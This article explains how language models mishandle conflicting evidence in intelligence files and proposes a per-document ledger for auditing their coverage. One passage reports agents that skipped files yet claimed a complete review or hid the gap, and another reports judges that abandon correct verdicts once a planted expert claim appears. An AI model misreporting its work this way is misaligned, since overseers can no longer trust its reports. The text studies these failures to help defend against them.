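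Liao and Liang trained 75 very small models on an artificial language in which the two rules always agreed. All 75 reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy. Liao and Liang then edited the texts so that the rules disagreed, and found that models trained on the same kind of data but from different random starting settings often responded differently. In one setup, three training runs produced models that responded as if they followed rarity on 10, 48 and 98 percent of the texts.

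Large language models may not behave like these toy models. But if they do, good scores on ordinary documents would not show how a model handles a file in which 40 old reports say a ship is seaworthy and one new report says its engine has failed.

### Signs of authority

Models also respond to a document's source. In Schuster, Gautam and Markert's *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 open models had to choose between two conflicting descriptions of a fictional person, place or thing. The researchers first measured each model's preference with no sources named, then measured how it changed when the descriptions were attributed to different invented sources. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

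These preferences may be sensible for everyday questions, but they work poorly for an intelligence file. If a foreign navy's press office announces that the fleet is ready and a welder in its shipyard reports that two ships have no propellers, the welder's access to the ships matters more than the fact that the press office is a government source and the welder is a private individual.

Models could also switch to information from the less credible source when it appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79 percent with extra training, but an analyst using a commercial model usually can't do this training herself.

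A model's own account of which sources it favors is also unreliable. In 38 of 195 comparisons, models that were asked directly which source was more credible reversed the preference they had shown when choosing between descriptions. A reviewer should therefore compare a model's stated reasons with how it actually treated similar sources.

Attributing a claim to a famous source doesn't always make a model more likely to accept it. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55 percent of the false claims, compared with 90 percent for unknown outlets. The identical text from rival agencies may have made the reports less credible. Models also prefer passages that look more relevant to the question, according to earlier work cited by Schuster and colleagues.

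### A conclusion already in the prompt

A user's guess can misdirect a search, but a stated conclusion also affects models that have already gathered the right evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether another AI system has completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and open files to check. Brown and colleagues then added one sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict, always the opposite of the judge's earlier one.

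That sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. It affected all four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the supposed expert. The two Claude models also reversed more often in runs where they investigated longer, so telling them to investigate longer may not help.

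In a more detailed test on Sonnet 4.6, asserting that a fault was present had much more effect than asking the model to check for it. Confident wording had more effect than hedged wording, and a remark from an expert had more effect than one from another AI model. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

An intelligence file often includes earlier assessments, so it is likely to contain sentences like these. An earlier assessment that the fleet will "very likely" sail comes from experts and sounds confident. But it may be based on the same agent's claim, the one the model is supposed to be weighing.

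### The model's own earlier answer

A model can also stick to a conclusion it reached itself. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with puzzles about made-up things, so the models couldn't rely on facts from training. A puzzle might state that things of one kind normally have a certain property, and ask whether a particular thing has it. New facts then arrived one at a time, some supporting the model's current answer and others defeating it, for instance by revealing an exception. A formal procedure determined the right answer at each step.

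The table shows how much more accurate each model was, in percentage points, when given supporting facts than when given defeating ones. "General rules" are rules with exceptions, and "categories" are properties that pass down through a hierarchy of kinds.

| Model | Gap, general rules | Gap, categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60 | 32 |
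| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −1 | 31 |

Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode came closest to avoiding the bias on both kinds of puzzle, but without reasoning it had one of the largest gaps. GPT-5-mini avoided the bias on categories but not on general rules.

Gemma-4-MoE showed almost no gap on general rules, but only because of the order of the questions. After each new fact, Sadhu and colleagues asked the models to answer the puzzle's question and then to judge whether the fact had strengthened or weakened the case. When they reversed the two questions, Gemma-4-MoE's gap rose from −1 to 26 points.

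Some models recognized contrary evidence without acting on it. GPT-5-mini recognized 95 percent of the time that a defeating fact weakened the case, but it gave the right new answer only 20 percent of the time. The equivalent in intelligence analysis would be a draft assessment that describes a contrary intercept accurately but keeps its original probability.

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, but inertia could also produce it. A model that always repeated its last answer would generally be right after supporting facts and wrong after defeating ones. The distinction matters little to an analyst who feeds in reports one by one, because the model keeps its first conclusion either way. The puzzles also have strict logical answers, so the gaps don't measure how much a model would shift on a report with a ratio of 1/5.

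### Findings that go unchecked

The direction of a finding can also affect whether a model checks it. Liu and Gao asked models to look for security flaws in pairs of computer functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The prompt included notes that appeared to come from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were true, some listed a missing safety check as present, and some listed an existing check as missing. The study covered 916 pairs and 11 model configurations.

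False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. A warning that a check was missing led the models to look for the check and find it, while an assurance gave them no reason to look. In a repeat of the experiment on seven new models, false assurances again moved verdicts more than false alarms did.

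If models read intelligence the same way, they might scrutinize a report that a naval base is quiet less than a report that it is busy. That would favor disconfirming documents when the leading conclusion is that an attack is coming, and confirming documents when it is that peace will hold. But the models in this experiment could check every note against the code, and an analyst usually can't check a report about a foreign base so directly.

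Brown and colleagues found roughly the opposite pattern. On four of their five sets of tasks, a false claim that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim that it had succeeded. This may be because their note was vague. A model can look for a named safety check and find it, but it is harder to disprove a claim that some unspecified requirement was missed. A vague warning in a file, such as "preparations may be under way", might therefore influence a model more than a specific one.

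### Setting up the comparison

The analyst should group the reports by original source before the model weighs them. Software can find straightforward copies, but reworded ones are harder to detect. The text-matching tool that Metales and colleagues used found none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A test based on shared names and numbers found 91 percent of one model's rewrites, but only 17 percent of articles that journalists had written from the same source. The analyst should therefore rely mainly on the source descriptions attached to the reports and use software as a second check.

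Grouping copies of the same report can help a good deal. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles and showed the models only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from more than half to 9 percent, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 points. For Llama 3.2, the share of true claims accepted fell by 10 points. Grouping doesn't protect against two agents who have agreed on the same false story.

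Telling the model to "count each source once" is a cruder remedy. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, this instruction nearly eliminated Haiku 5.5's error when the reports were pure copies. But it made Opus 5.5 and Sol worse whenever the reports were only partly dependent, because it excluded real evidence. A note saying that copies add nothing, but that separate reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four newer models. For the fleet, the note might say that four of the five reports are copies of the first. If two officers had questioned the agent separately, both reports should stay in.

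The analyst should also have the model assess how reliable each source is before it assesses which conclusion the source's report supports. In one session, the model can rate each source's access, record and possible motives without seeing the question about the fleet or what the source reported. In a second session, it can estimate how likely each report would be if the fleet were about to sail and if it weren't. A reviewer can then check whether the model's ratings of contrary sources changed after it saw their reports.

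Doing the final multiplication in a spreadsheet avoids the problem of a model that recognizes contrary evidence but keeps its answer. The estimates still need checking. In the reversed-order puzzles, for example, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at recognizing that a fact weakened the case fell from 97 to 26 percent, so the analyst should try her own prompts in more than one order.

Checking important claims in a separate step may help too. When Liu and Gao had a model verify each note individually and then showed it which notes had failed, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

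Finally, as with the search, the preferred answer should stay out of the prompt, because a warning to ignore it is a weaker protection. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With this warning, the false note overturned 5 percent of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18 percent. But when the judge's own verdict was wrong and the note was right, the judge corrected itself only 12 percent of the time, down from 30 percent. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general warnings about bias reduced some biases in three older models but made biases in judging probabilities slightly worse.

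Earlier assessments need the same care, since they also contain conclusions. The analyst can hold them back until the model has recorded its own probability estimate from the underlying reports, then add them and ask for a second estimate. If the estimate changes, the model should cite a fact or argument in the earlier assessments that wasn't in the reports.

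## What is left out when the assessment is written

A model can find a contrary report, read it and weigh it correctly, and then leave it out of the assessment. Suppose a model correctly writes "roughly even chance" of an attack for the earlier 30-report file, but describes only the confirming reports. The official can't see why the chance isn't higher, and when a new report arrives, she can't tell whether it settles one of the doubts. The omission can also carry over to the next assessment, because this one goes into its file. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no text to inspect, so checking the citations won't reveal it.

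### Length, coherence and repeated merging

A two-page assessment can't describe every report. If it has room for three of the 30 and they are chosen at random, all ten disconfirming reports will be left out 28 percent of the time. Models don't choose at random, though, and can easily give more weight to a point that appears in eight reports than to one that appears in a single report, even if the eight share a source.

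A coherent story is also easier to write from reports that agree, because they fit into one argument. Including a contrary report means explaining the conflict and perhaps reaching a more hesitant conclusion. Leaving it out makes the text shorter and smoother, so a request for brevity and clarity encourages the model to omit it.

The third cause is repeated merging. When software summarizes a large file in batches and then summarizes the summaries, a finding can be dropped at any step. If each of three merges keeps a finding from a single report with probability 0.8, the finding reaches the final text with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, about half the time.

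| Chance of surviving each merge | After one merge | After two | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% |

These figures assume that a finding's chance of surviving a merge doesn't depend on whether it survived earlier ones. In practice, a finding that looked important enough to survive one merge is probably more likely than average to survive the next, so the losses may level off.

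Merging can produce selective neglect even if every copy of every finding has the same chance of survival. Suppose a confirming finding appears in three separate branches of the process, which meet only in the final text, and a contrary finding appears in one. The chance that at least one copy reaches the final text is 88 percent (1 − 0.488³) for the confirming finding and 51 percent for the contrary one. If each of the 20 confirming reports in the 30-report file had circulated in three branches and each of the ten disconfirming reports in one, those use rates would center the judgment on 84 percent instead of 50.

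### Deep research products

Deep research products are search agents that write long reports with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited the versions of several such products that were publicly available in August 2025. They asked 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contentious issues. Many of the questions leaned one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model then labeled each statement in the answers as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side.

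| Product | One-sided answers | One-sided and strongly confident | Statements per answer | Share of statements relevant to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 142 | 88% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 53 | 46% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30 | 23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 24 | 12% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 37 | 13% |

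A lack of space can't explain the GPT-5 result, because GPT-5's answers averaged 142 statements and one contrary statement would have avoided the label. When Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 why we should ban bottled water and then why we should not, it mostly argued whichever side the question implied.

The measure is lenient in that way, but it also counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided, which is harsh. Gemini's answers averaged only about three relevant statements and Copilot's about five, so their high rates of one-sidedness may partly reflect these low counts. The questions also invite one-sided answers, since someone who asks why we should ban bottled water is asking for reasons to ban it. Venkit and colleagues report how some of the model's other labels compare with human judgments, but they give no such figure for the labels that determine one-sidedness.

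One-sided searching may also explain part of the result, since the audit doesn't show whether the model failed to find the missing side or found it and left it out when writing.

No one seems to have repeated the audit in 2026, so its rates may not hold for current products. *Super Research* (2026) proposes a measure that would suit an intelligence assessment better. It scores whether a report's certainty and distribution of evidence match how ambiguous the underlying research is, so a report on a fairly settled question wouldn't need to give both sides equal room.

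### Summaries of many speakers

A parliamentary debate shares some features with an intelligence file, including many named sources, several languages and open disagreement. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) ran a controlled test with set prompts. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in all.

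To find out which speakers the summaries left out, the researchers gave each summary to a different model and asked it to reconstruct what each speaker had said. They then scored how close each reconstruction was in meaning to the original speech. A speaker whom the summary ignored scores 0. A legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.56 in a small example, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing speakers.

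The table gives the scores that their regression coefficients imply for the first speaker, a middle speaker and the last speaker. In the one-step method, the model summarized the whole debate at once. In the two-level method, it first summarized each speech by filling in a fixed form with fields for issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the entries in each field across speeches and wrote the final summary from those.

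| Model | One step: first | Middle | Last | Two levels: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

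Whether a speaker was left out depended in large part on when they spoke. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late ones and left out many speakers in the middle altogether. The effect of position was smallest for GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues say in one place that GPT-5 showed no such effect and in another that all the models showed a strong one, but their regression shows that it represented later speakers modestly less well.

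The two-level method made the scores more even, partly by lowering the top ones. Haiku's score for a middle speaker rose from 0.18 to 0.21, but its score for the first speaker fell from 0.35 to 0.26. That might still be better for an intelligence assessment, because losing content evenly from every report is less likely to slant the judgment. Summarizing each speech and merging the results once was not enough, and in Phi-4 and Gemma 3 it made the effect of position stronger.

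The Claude models also represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than English speakers, even when working from official English translations. Some of that gap may come from the translations or from the similarity score, which is less reliable for rarer languages. After allowing for speaking order, the Claude models included more of what left-of-center speakers had said. Phi-4 showed a similar tendency, but only when it first summarized each speech separately. When it summarized the speeches in one step, it left out so many speakers that no party difference could be detected. Fixing a position effect may therefore reveal a slant that the omissions had hidden.

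Instructing the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the position bias, and it lowered GPT-5's scores throughout. A line in the prompt asking for balance probably offers little protection.

A larger test, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), had 18 models summarize opinions from a collection of 3,000 and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority views.

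### Conflicting research findings

Summaries of research can omit a disagreement between studies or the conditions attached to a single finding. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) cites DeYoung and others (2024) and Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) for the finding that models can drift toward a false consensus when sources conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee studied overgeneralization in summaries of scientific research. In a naval file, overgeneralizing might turn "two of the five supply ships had no fuel on 3 October" into "the supply ships lack fuel", or present an unconfirmed sighting as fact.

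Newer models still leave out useful information. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The texts included science articles and sets of news stories. Raters who didn't know which summaries were human ranked the human one above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons.

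The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on five-point scales, but raters found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 more coherent, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The models' summaries were less informative even though they were longer relative to the source. Liu and colleagues didn't report separately on contrary information, but their results show that a text can read better while containing less important information. In *AutoJourn* (2026), a demonstration news system, a paragraph that merged opposing views scored slightly lower for fluency than one-sided summaries did, which is a weaker hint in the same direction.

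Models seem to omit more when the important sentences are few and scattered. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) tested eight small open models on long legal opinions, where the issues, reasons and conclusions made up 8 percent of the text but two-thirds of the human summaries. The models' summaries covered 45 to 73 percent of this content, compared with about 98 percent for the human ones. On scientific articles, where arguments appear throughout, the better models came close to the human summaries. A long cable with one important sentence is more like the legal opinions. Larger models may well do better.

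### Combining positions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues tried to preserve disagreement by settling what the sources say before the model writes any prose. They used film reviews because critics often disagree. About 40 percent of the films had openly opposing opinions on at least one aspect, such as the script or the pacing.

A model first recorded each critic's opinion on seven aspects. A formula then computed the overall set of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics taken together, averaging any that tied. Finally, a language model turned the result into a paragraph. The table compares this method with asking a model to combine all the reviews in one text. The scores, from 1 to 10, are another model's ratings of how clearly each summary showed the critics' disagreements.

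| Model | All reviews combined during writing | Positions combined before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method improved the weak models' scores on this measure and lowered GPT-5's, though GPT-5 got better at preserving whether each opinion was positive or negative. The authors read summaries for 50 films and found that GPT-5 explicitly separated majority from minority opinions when it worked directly from the reviews. With a strong model, the intermediate step may remove detail that the model would have used well.

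The formula is also a poor fit for intelligence. Suppose 20 reports say the fleet is ready and ten say it isn't. The verdict "ready" disagrees with ten reports and "not ready" disagrees with 20, so software that simply adds up the disagreements picks "ready", and the ten contrary reports have no further influence. It also counts every report equally, even if some are unreliable or share a source. An analyst can still usefully record what each document says in a fixed form, without adding up the disagreements to choose a verdict.

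### Letting each document answer separately

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the documents separate for longer. The system plans a few topics, picks the documents that seem relevant to each one, and writes a question tailored to each of those documents. A separate model call then answers each question from its document alone, giving facts for "yes" and for "no". The system puts the answers in an outline by topic, with each document's number, and writes the final summary from the outline.

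They tested the system with GPT-4 on yes-or-no debate questions, each with about ten documents. Every method had to produce three paragraphs of three sentences each, with instructions to use as many documents as possible. The figures below are for 183 questions from a debate website.

| Method | Share of documents cited in the summary |
|---|---|
| Separate answers and an outline (MoDS) | 87% |
| Summarize each document, then merge the summaries | 79% |
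| All documents in one long prompt | 59% |
| Revise one draft as each document arrives | 56% |

The last row is the closest evidence here on repeated compression. If each revision kept an earlier citation 86 percent of the time, a draft revised about ten times would cite roughly the share in that row, although Balepur and colleagues didn't measure the loss per revision. Merging separate summaries in a single step preserved a much larger share.

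Two further comparisons suggest why the system works. When a single prompt replaced the separate answers, the share of documents represented under each topic of the outline fell from 78 to 46 percent. In a version that generated an answer from every document, replacing the outline with ordinary prose lowered the share of documents cited in the summary from 89 to 78 percent. The form of the intermediate text therefore matters, as well as the number of steps. This may also explain why an extra level improved the parliamentary summaries, since that method sorted the content under fixed headings.

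The 76 people who compared the summaries found MoDS more balanced and about as readable as the alternatives. But the test used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a single run. A summary can also cite a document without conveying the document's main point. The system was only 80 percent accurate at labeling facts as supporting "yes" or "no", and in an intelligence assessment, that kind of error could present a contrary report as a confirming one.

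### How closely these tests resemble an intelligence file

Only the DeepTRACE results come from products in the form the public used. The other results come from controlled tests, which make it easier to trace an omission to its cause but may not reflect how an agency's own system behaves.

Balance is a sensible goal for debate questions, because they are often partly about values and the test designers chose ones with a good case on each side. But whether a fleet will sail is a factual question, and the evidence may strongly favor one answer. A model that gave a rumor as much space as a reliable intercept would score well on balance even though its analysis was poor.

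Film reviews are even less like intelligence reporting, because each critic is an authority on her own opinion and counting critics is a fair way to describe the disagreement. The parliamentary debates are closer, because the summary has to say who claimed what, but an assessment doesn't have to treat each source equally. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often an assessment would omit a contrary report. The causes of omission are more likely to apply, because agencies also limit length, merge summaries and work from files where contrary evidence is less common than the rest.

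### Extracting, ordering and shortening

The analyst should have the model extract the findings before it writes. Writing one note per report, as described earlier, already does most of this, but fixed fields would improve it. Each note could record the source, the finding, its date and place, any qualification in the original words, and which hypothesis the finding favors and how strongly. Every report should get a note, even if it looks irrelevant. Coverage rose slightly when Balepur and colleagues had their system take answers from all the documents. A person should check which hypothesis each finding is recorded as favoring, given how often their system got the direction wrong.

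The model should then write the case against the leading conclusion before the case for it. None of the studies above tested this order, so it is worth trying on old files before relying on it. The reasoning is that doubts written after the supporting argument have less room and fit less well into the text. The contrary case needn't be as long as the supporting one. A practical rule is to include any line of evidence whose removal would change the probability term. In the 30-report file, even one disconfirming report passes that test. Several such reports can share a sentence if they make the same point.

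Finally, the analyst should avoid summarizing summaries. The assessment is already two steps from the reports, because it is written from notes on them. People often write the summary paragraph at the top, the briefing slide and the talking points each from the one before, which adds a step each time. It is safer to write them all from the notes. When the text is too long, the analyst should first cut confirming reports that repeat a point already made. Even the shortest version should keep the main contrary finding, which can fit in ten words, as in "despite reports that the supply ships are in dry dock".

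## Checking by accounting for every document

To find out whether a model neglected part of the file, a reviewer has to start from the file. A neglected document usually leaves no trace in the finished assessment, so the more obvious checks, which start there, will usually miss it.

### What citation checks miss

The standard measure for citations in AI-written reports is citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support. The reviewer checks each claim only against its cited source, so a contrary report that the model never opened can't lower the score. If an assessment makes 12 claims and its sources support all of them, it scores 100 percent, whether the file has 12 documents or 2,000. It could also meet Directive 206's endnote requirements.

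Citation checks are still worth running because they catch inventions and misreadings. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source research systems by comparing each component's output with the text it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 31 percent of the sampled sentences from the component that assembles the final report had unsupported content or faulty citations. Fixing all such sentences would make the report more accurate, but it wouldn't restore any document the system had left out.

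### Asking a model what is missing

A reviewer could instead give a second model the file and the draft, and ask it whether the draft omits anything important. Models have done badly at much easier versions of this task.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10 percent of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and sets of changes to computer code, and the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. The score, F1, reaches 100 only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2.

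Fu and colleagues also tried two variations on three of the models. In one, they added lines about Harry Potter instead of removing any. In the other, they removed lines but put the words "missing line" in each gap.

| Model | Poems: removed | Poems: removed, gaps marked | Poems: added | Code: removed | Code: removed, gaps marked | Code: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
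| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

On average, the models scored 57 points lower on removed lines than on added ones. Marking the gaps raised their overall scores by 16 to 22 points. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is responsible, since a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. The gain from the markers fits that explanation. The markers don't help a reviewer, though, because she would have to know where the gaps are to mark them.

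These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better at this task, which a simple program could solve. But reviewing an assessment is harder than comparing a file with a copy that has a few lines deleted. An assessment leaves out nearly everything on purpose, so the model has to pick out the few omissions that matter. The models also tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single missing contrary report may be especially hard to find.

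Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a task closer to a real review. Some doctors use AI systems to draft clinical notes from consultations, and a second model, the judge, can check each note against the transcript. The main test used 495 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one error. The error was an omitted fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

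Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, all built on the same model. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges rated the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly, and software-optimized prompts were no better on new notes. Explicitly telling one judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13 to 26 percent, but that judge also flagged 12 percent of the complete notes.

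People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

### Asking about one item at a time

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues split the question into steps. One model, which did not see the note, listed the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, and another graded how important each was. The judge then checked whether each fact was in the note, and the system flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. A second method used a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them itself, and let it reason at length.

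| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| One overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate answers mattered more than the list, since a judge that received the list but still gave one overall score gained only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate answers into a coverage score also lost most of their benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. On a smaller set of notes, such a score caught 7.6 percent of the notes with omissions, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6 percent with the same rate of false alarms. A reviewer of an intelligence file should also be wary of a total such as "97 percent of documents covered", because in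 the earlier 30-report example, an assessment that used 97 percent of the file still put the probability 11 points off.

Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both methods did worst when the fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the critical-fact rule caught none. A checker could miss an omission in the same way if the dry dock appears in a background paragraph of an assessment but is left out of the judgment.

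Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models were much better at deciding whether a given word fitted a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", than at listing all the words that did from a set of 15. The gap was between 0.25 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it didn't close in larger models. Reasoning nearly eliminated it for GPT-5.1, but only on tasks with a short, exact rule, unlike "counts against the leading conclusion". When fairly small models reviewed finished lists, they noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. It is therefore better to take one document at a time and ask a model whether that document counts against the conclusion than to ask for a list of all the documents that do.

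### Building the ledger

A document ledger extends that question to the whole file. It is a table with one row per document, showing what the document bears on, in which direction, and what the model or analyst did with it. The fixed-field notes recommended earlier can serve as the rows, as long as every document gets one.

1. Number every document before any search begins, including duplicates and files that won't open.
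2. Have the model read each document alone or in a small batch. Give it the question and the possible answers in neutral wording, but not the draft, the leading conclusion or any earlier assessment.
3. Record whether the document bears on the question, which answer it favors and how strongly, its original source, and a passage copied word for word. If the model sets the document aside, record the reason.
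4. Reconcile the number of documents with the number of rows.
5. Compare each row with the draft, and mark whether the draft used the document.
6. Have a person read every row that contradicts the conclusion and that the draft didn't use.

Reading documents separately seems to reduce errors. In Hirsch and colleagues' tests, AI-Q's search component made mistakes in 4 percent of the snippets it copied from single documents, but in 62 percent of the sentences that summarized all the results of a query. Copying is easier than summarizing, which explains some of the difference. Still, the other two systems made mistakes in only 1 and 15 percent of sentences when they summarized single documents. Irrelevant documents can also reduce accuracy. Sánchez (2026) found in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that six leading models answered financial questions 4 to 18 points less accurately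 when they had to search a full set of documents than when they had only the relevant ones, though several of the paper's conclusions depend on how its software graded the answers.

Ordinary software should work through the numbered list and call the model for each document, because a search agent told to "read everything" often won't. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files that fitted in their context windows. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent saw no part of at least one file. In 80 percent of these incomplete runs, its final report claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol covered every file in about 40 percent of their runs. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so agents may do better on easier ones. Still, a model's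 statement that it has read every document is weak evidence that it did.

The counts should therefore come from the software's log. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), an evaluation of how AI agents use their memory, has a suitable rule: it gives credit only for text that the reading tool returned and that stayed in the model's context. Search excerpts, failed reads and omitted text don't count. With 2,000 numbered documents, the reconciliation might show that the model read 1,960 and that 40 wouldn't open. Of the 1,960 it read, the draft used 150, the model set 1,770 aside with a reason, and another 40 are relevant but unused. The reviewer should compare the document numbers as well as the totals, since one duplicated row and one missing row leave the total unchanged. The 40 files that wouldn't open are a gap in the evidence, and a serious one if they mostly come from the same source.

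To compare each row with the draft, the model should answer a closed question, such as "Does the draft take account of the supply ships being in dock until March?", and quote the sentence that does. It is probably safest to put this question both before and after the draft, because models found fewer of the missing lines in poems when Fu and colleagues moved their instructions from before the texts to after them.

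### A sample ledger

In this invented case, the question is whether a fleet will sail or stay in port this month. The draft puts the probability of sailing at 75 percent. The ratios are likelihood ratios for sailing, so a ratio below 1 is evidence against sailing.

| No. | Document | Favors | Ratio | Copied passage | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's report from a port clerk | sailing | 2 | "Crews must be aboard by the 14th" | used |
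| 2 | Second interview with the same clerk | sailing | 1 | "He again gave the 14th as the date" | set aside: repeats no. 1 |
| 3 | Shipyard schedule | staying | 1/3 | "Both supply ships in dock until March" | unused |
| 4 | Local newspaper | staying | 1/1.25 | "The navy band will play at the fair on the 20th" | unused |
| 5 | Satellite image report | sailing | 1.5 | "Fuel barges alongside four destroyers" | used |
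| 6 | Fishing notice | neither | 1 | "No nets north of the cape" | set aside: different coast |

A model that reads document 2 alone can't tell that the document repeats document 1, so it would probably give document 2 a ratio of 2 as well. An analyst or a program has to group the rows by source afterward and correct the ratio.

The draft started from even odds and multiplied them by 2 and 1.5 to get 3 to 1, or 75 percent. It used neither document 3 nor document 4, which contradict its conclusion, so a person has to read them. If she accepts both ratios, the odds fall to 3 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.8, or 44 percent, and the term changes from "likely" to "unlikely". If she instead decides that the band can play whether or not the fleet sails, and sets document 4 aside for that reason, the probability is 50 percent.

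### Recording what contradicts what

The "favors" column shows that a document counts against the conclusion, but not which part of the argument it undermines. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that readers should be able to trace every important claim in an AI research report to specific evidence, which they call claim-level auditability. They propose a more detailed record, the semantic provenance graph, which links each claim to sources and reasoning steps and labels each link "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A reviewer can then look up everything that contradicts a given claim. If the draft asserts that the fleet is ready for a long voyage, the shipyard schedule would have a "contradicts" link to that sentence. A later report that one of the two supply ships has left the dock would have a "refines" link to the schedule.

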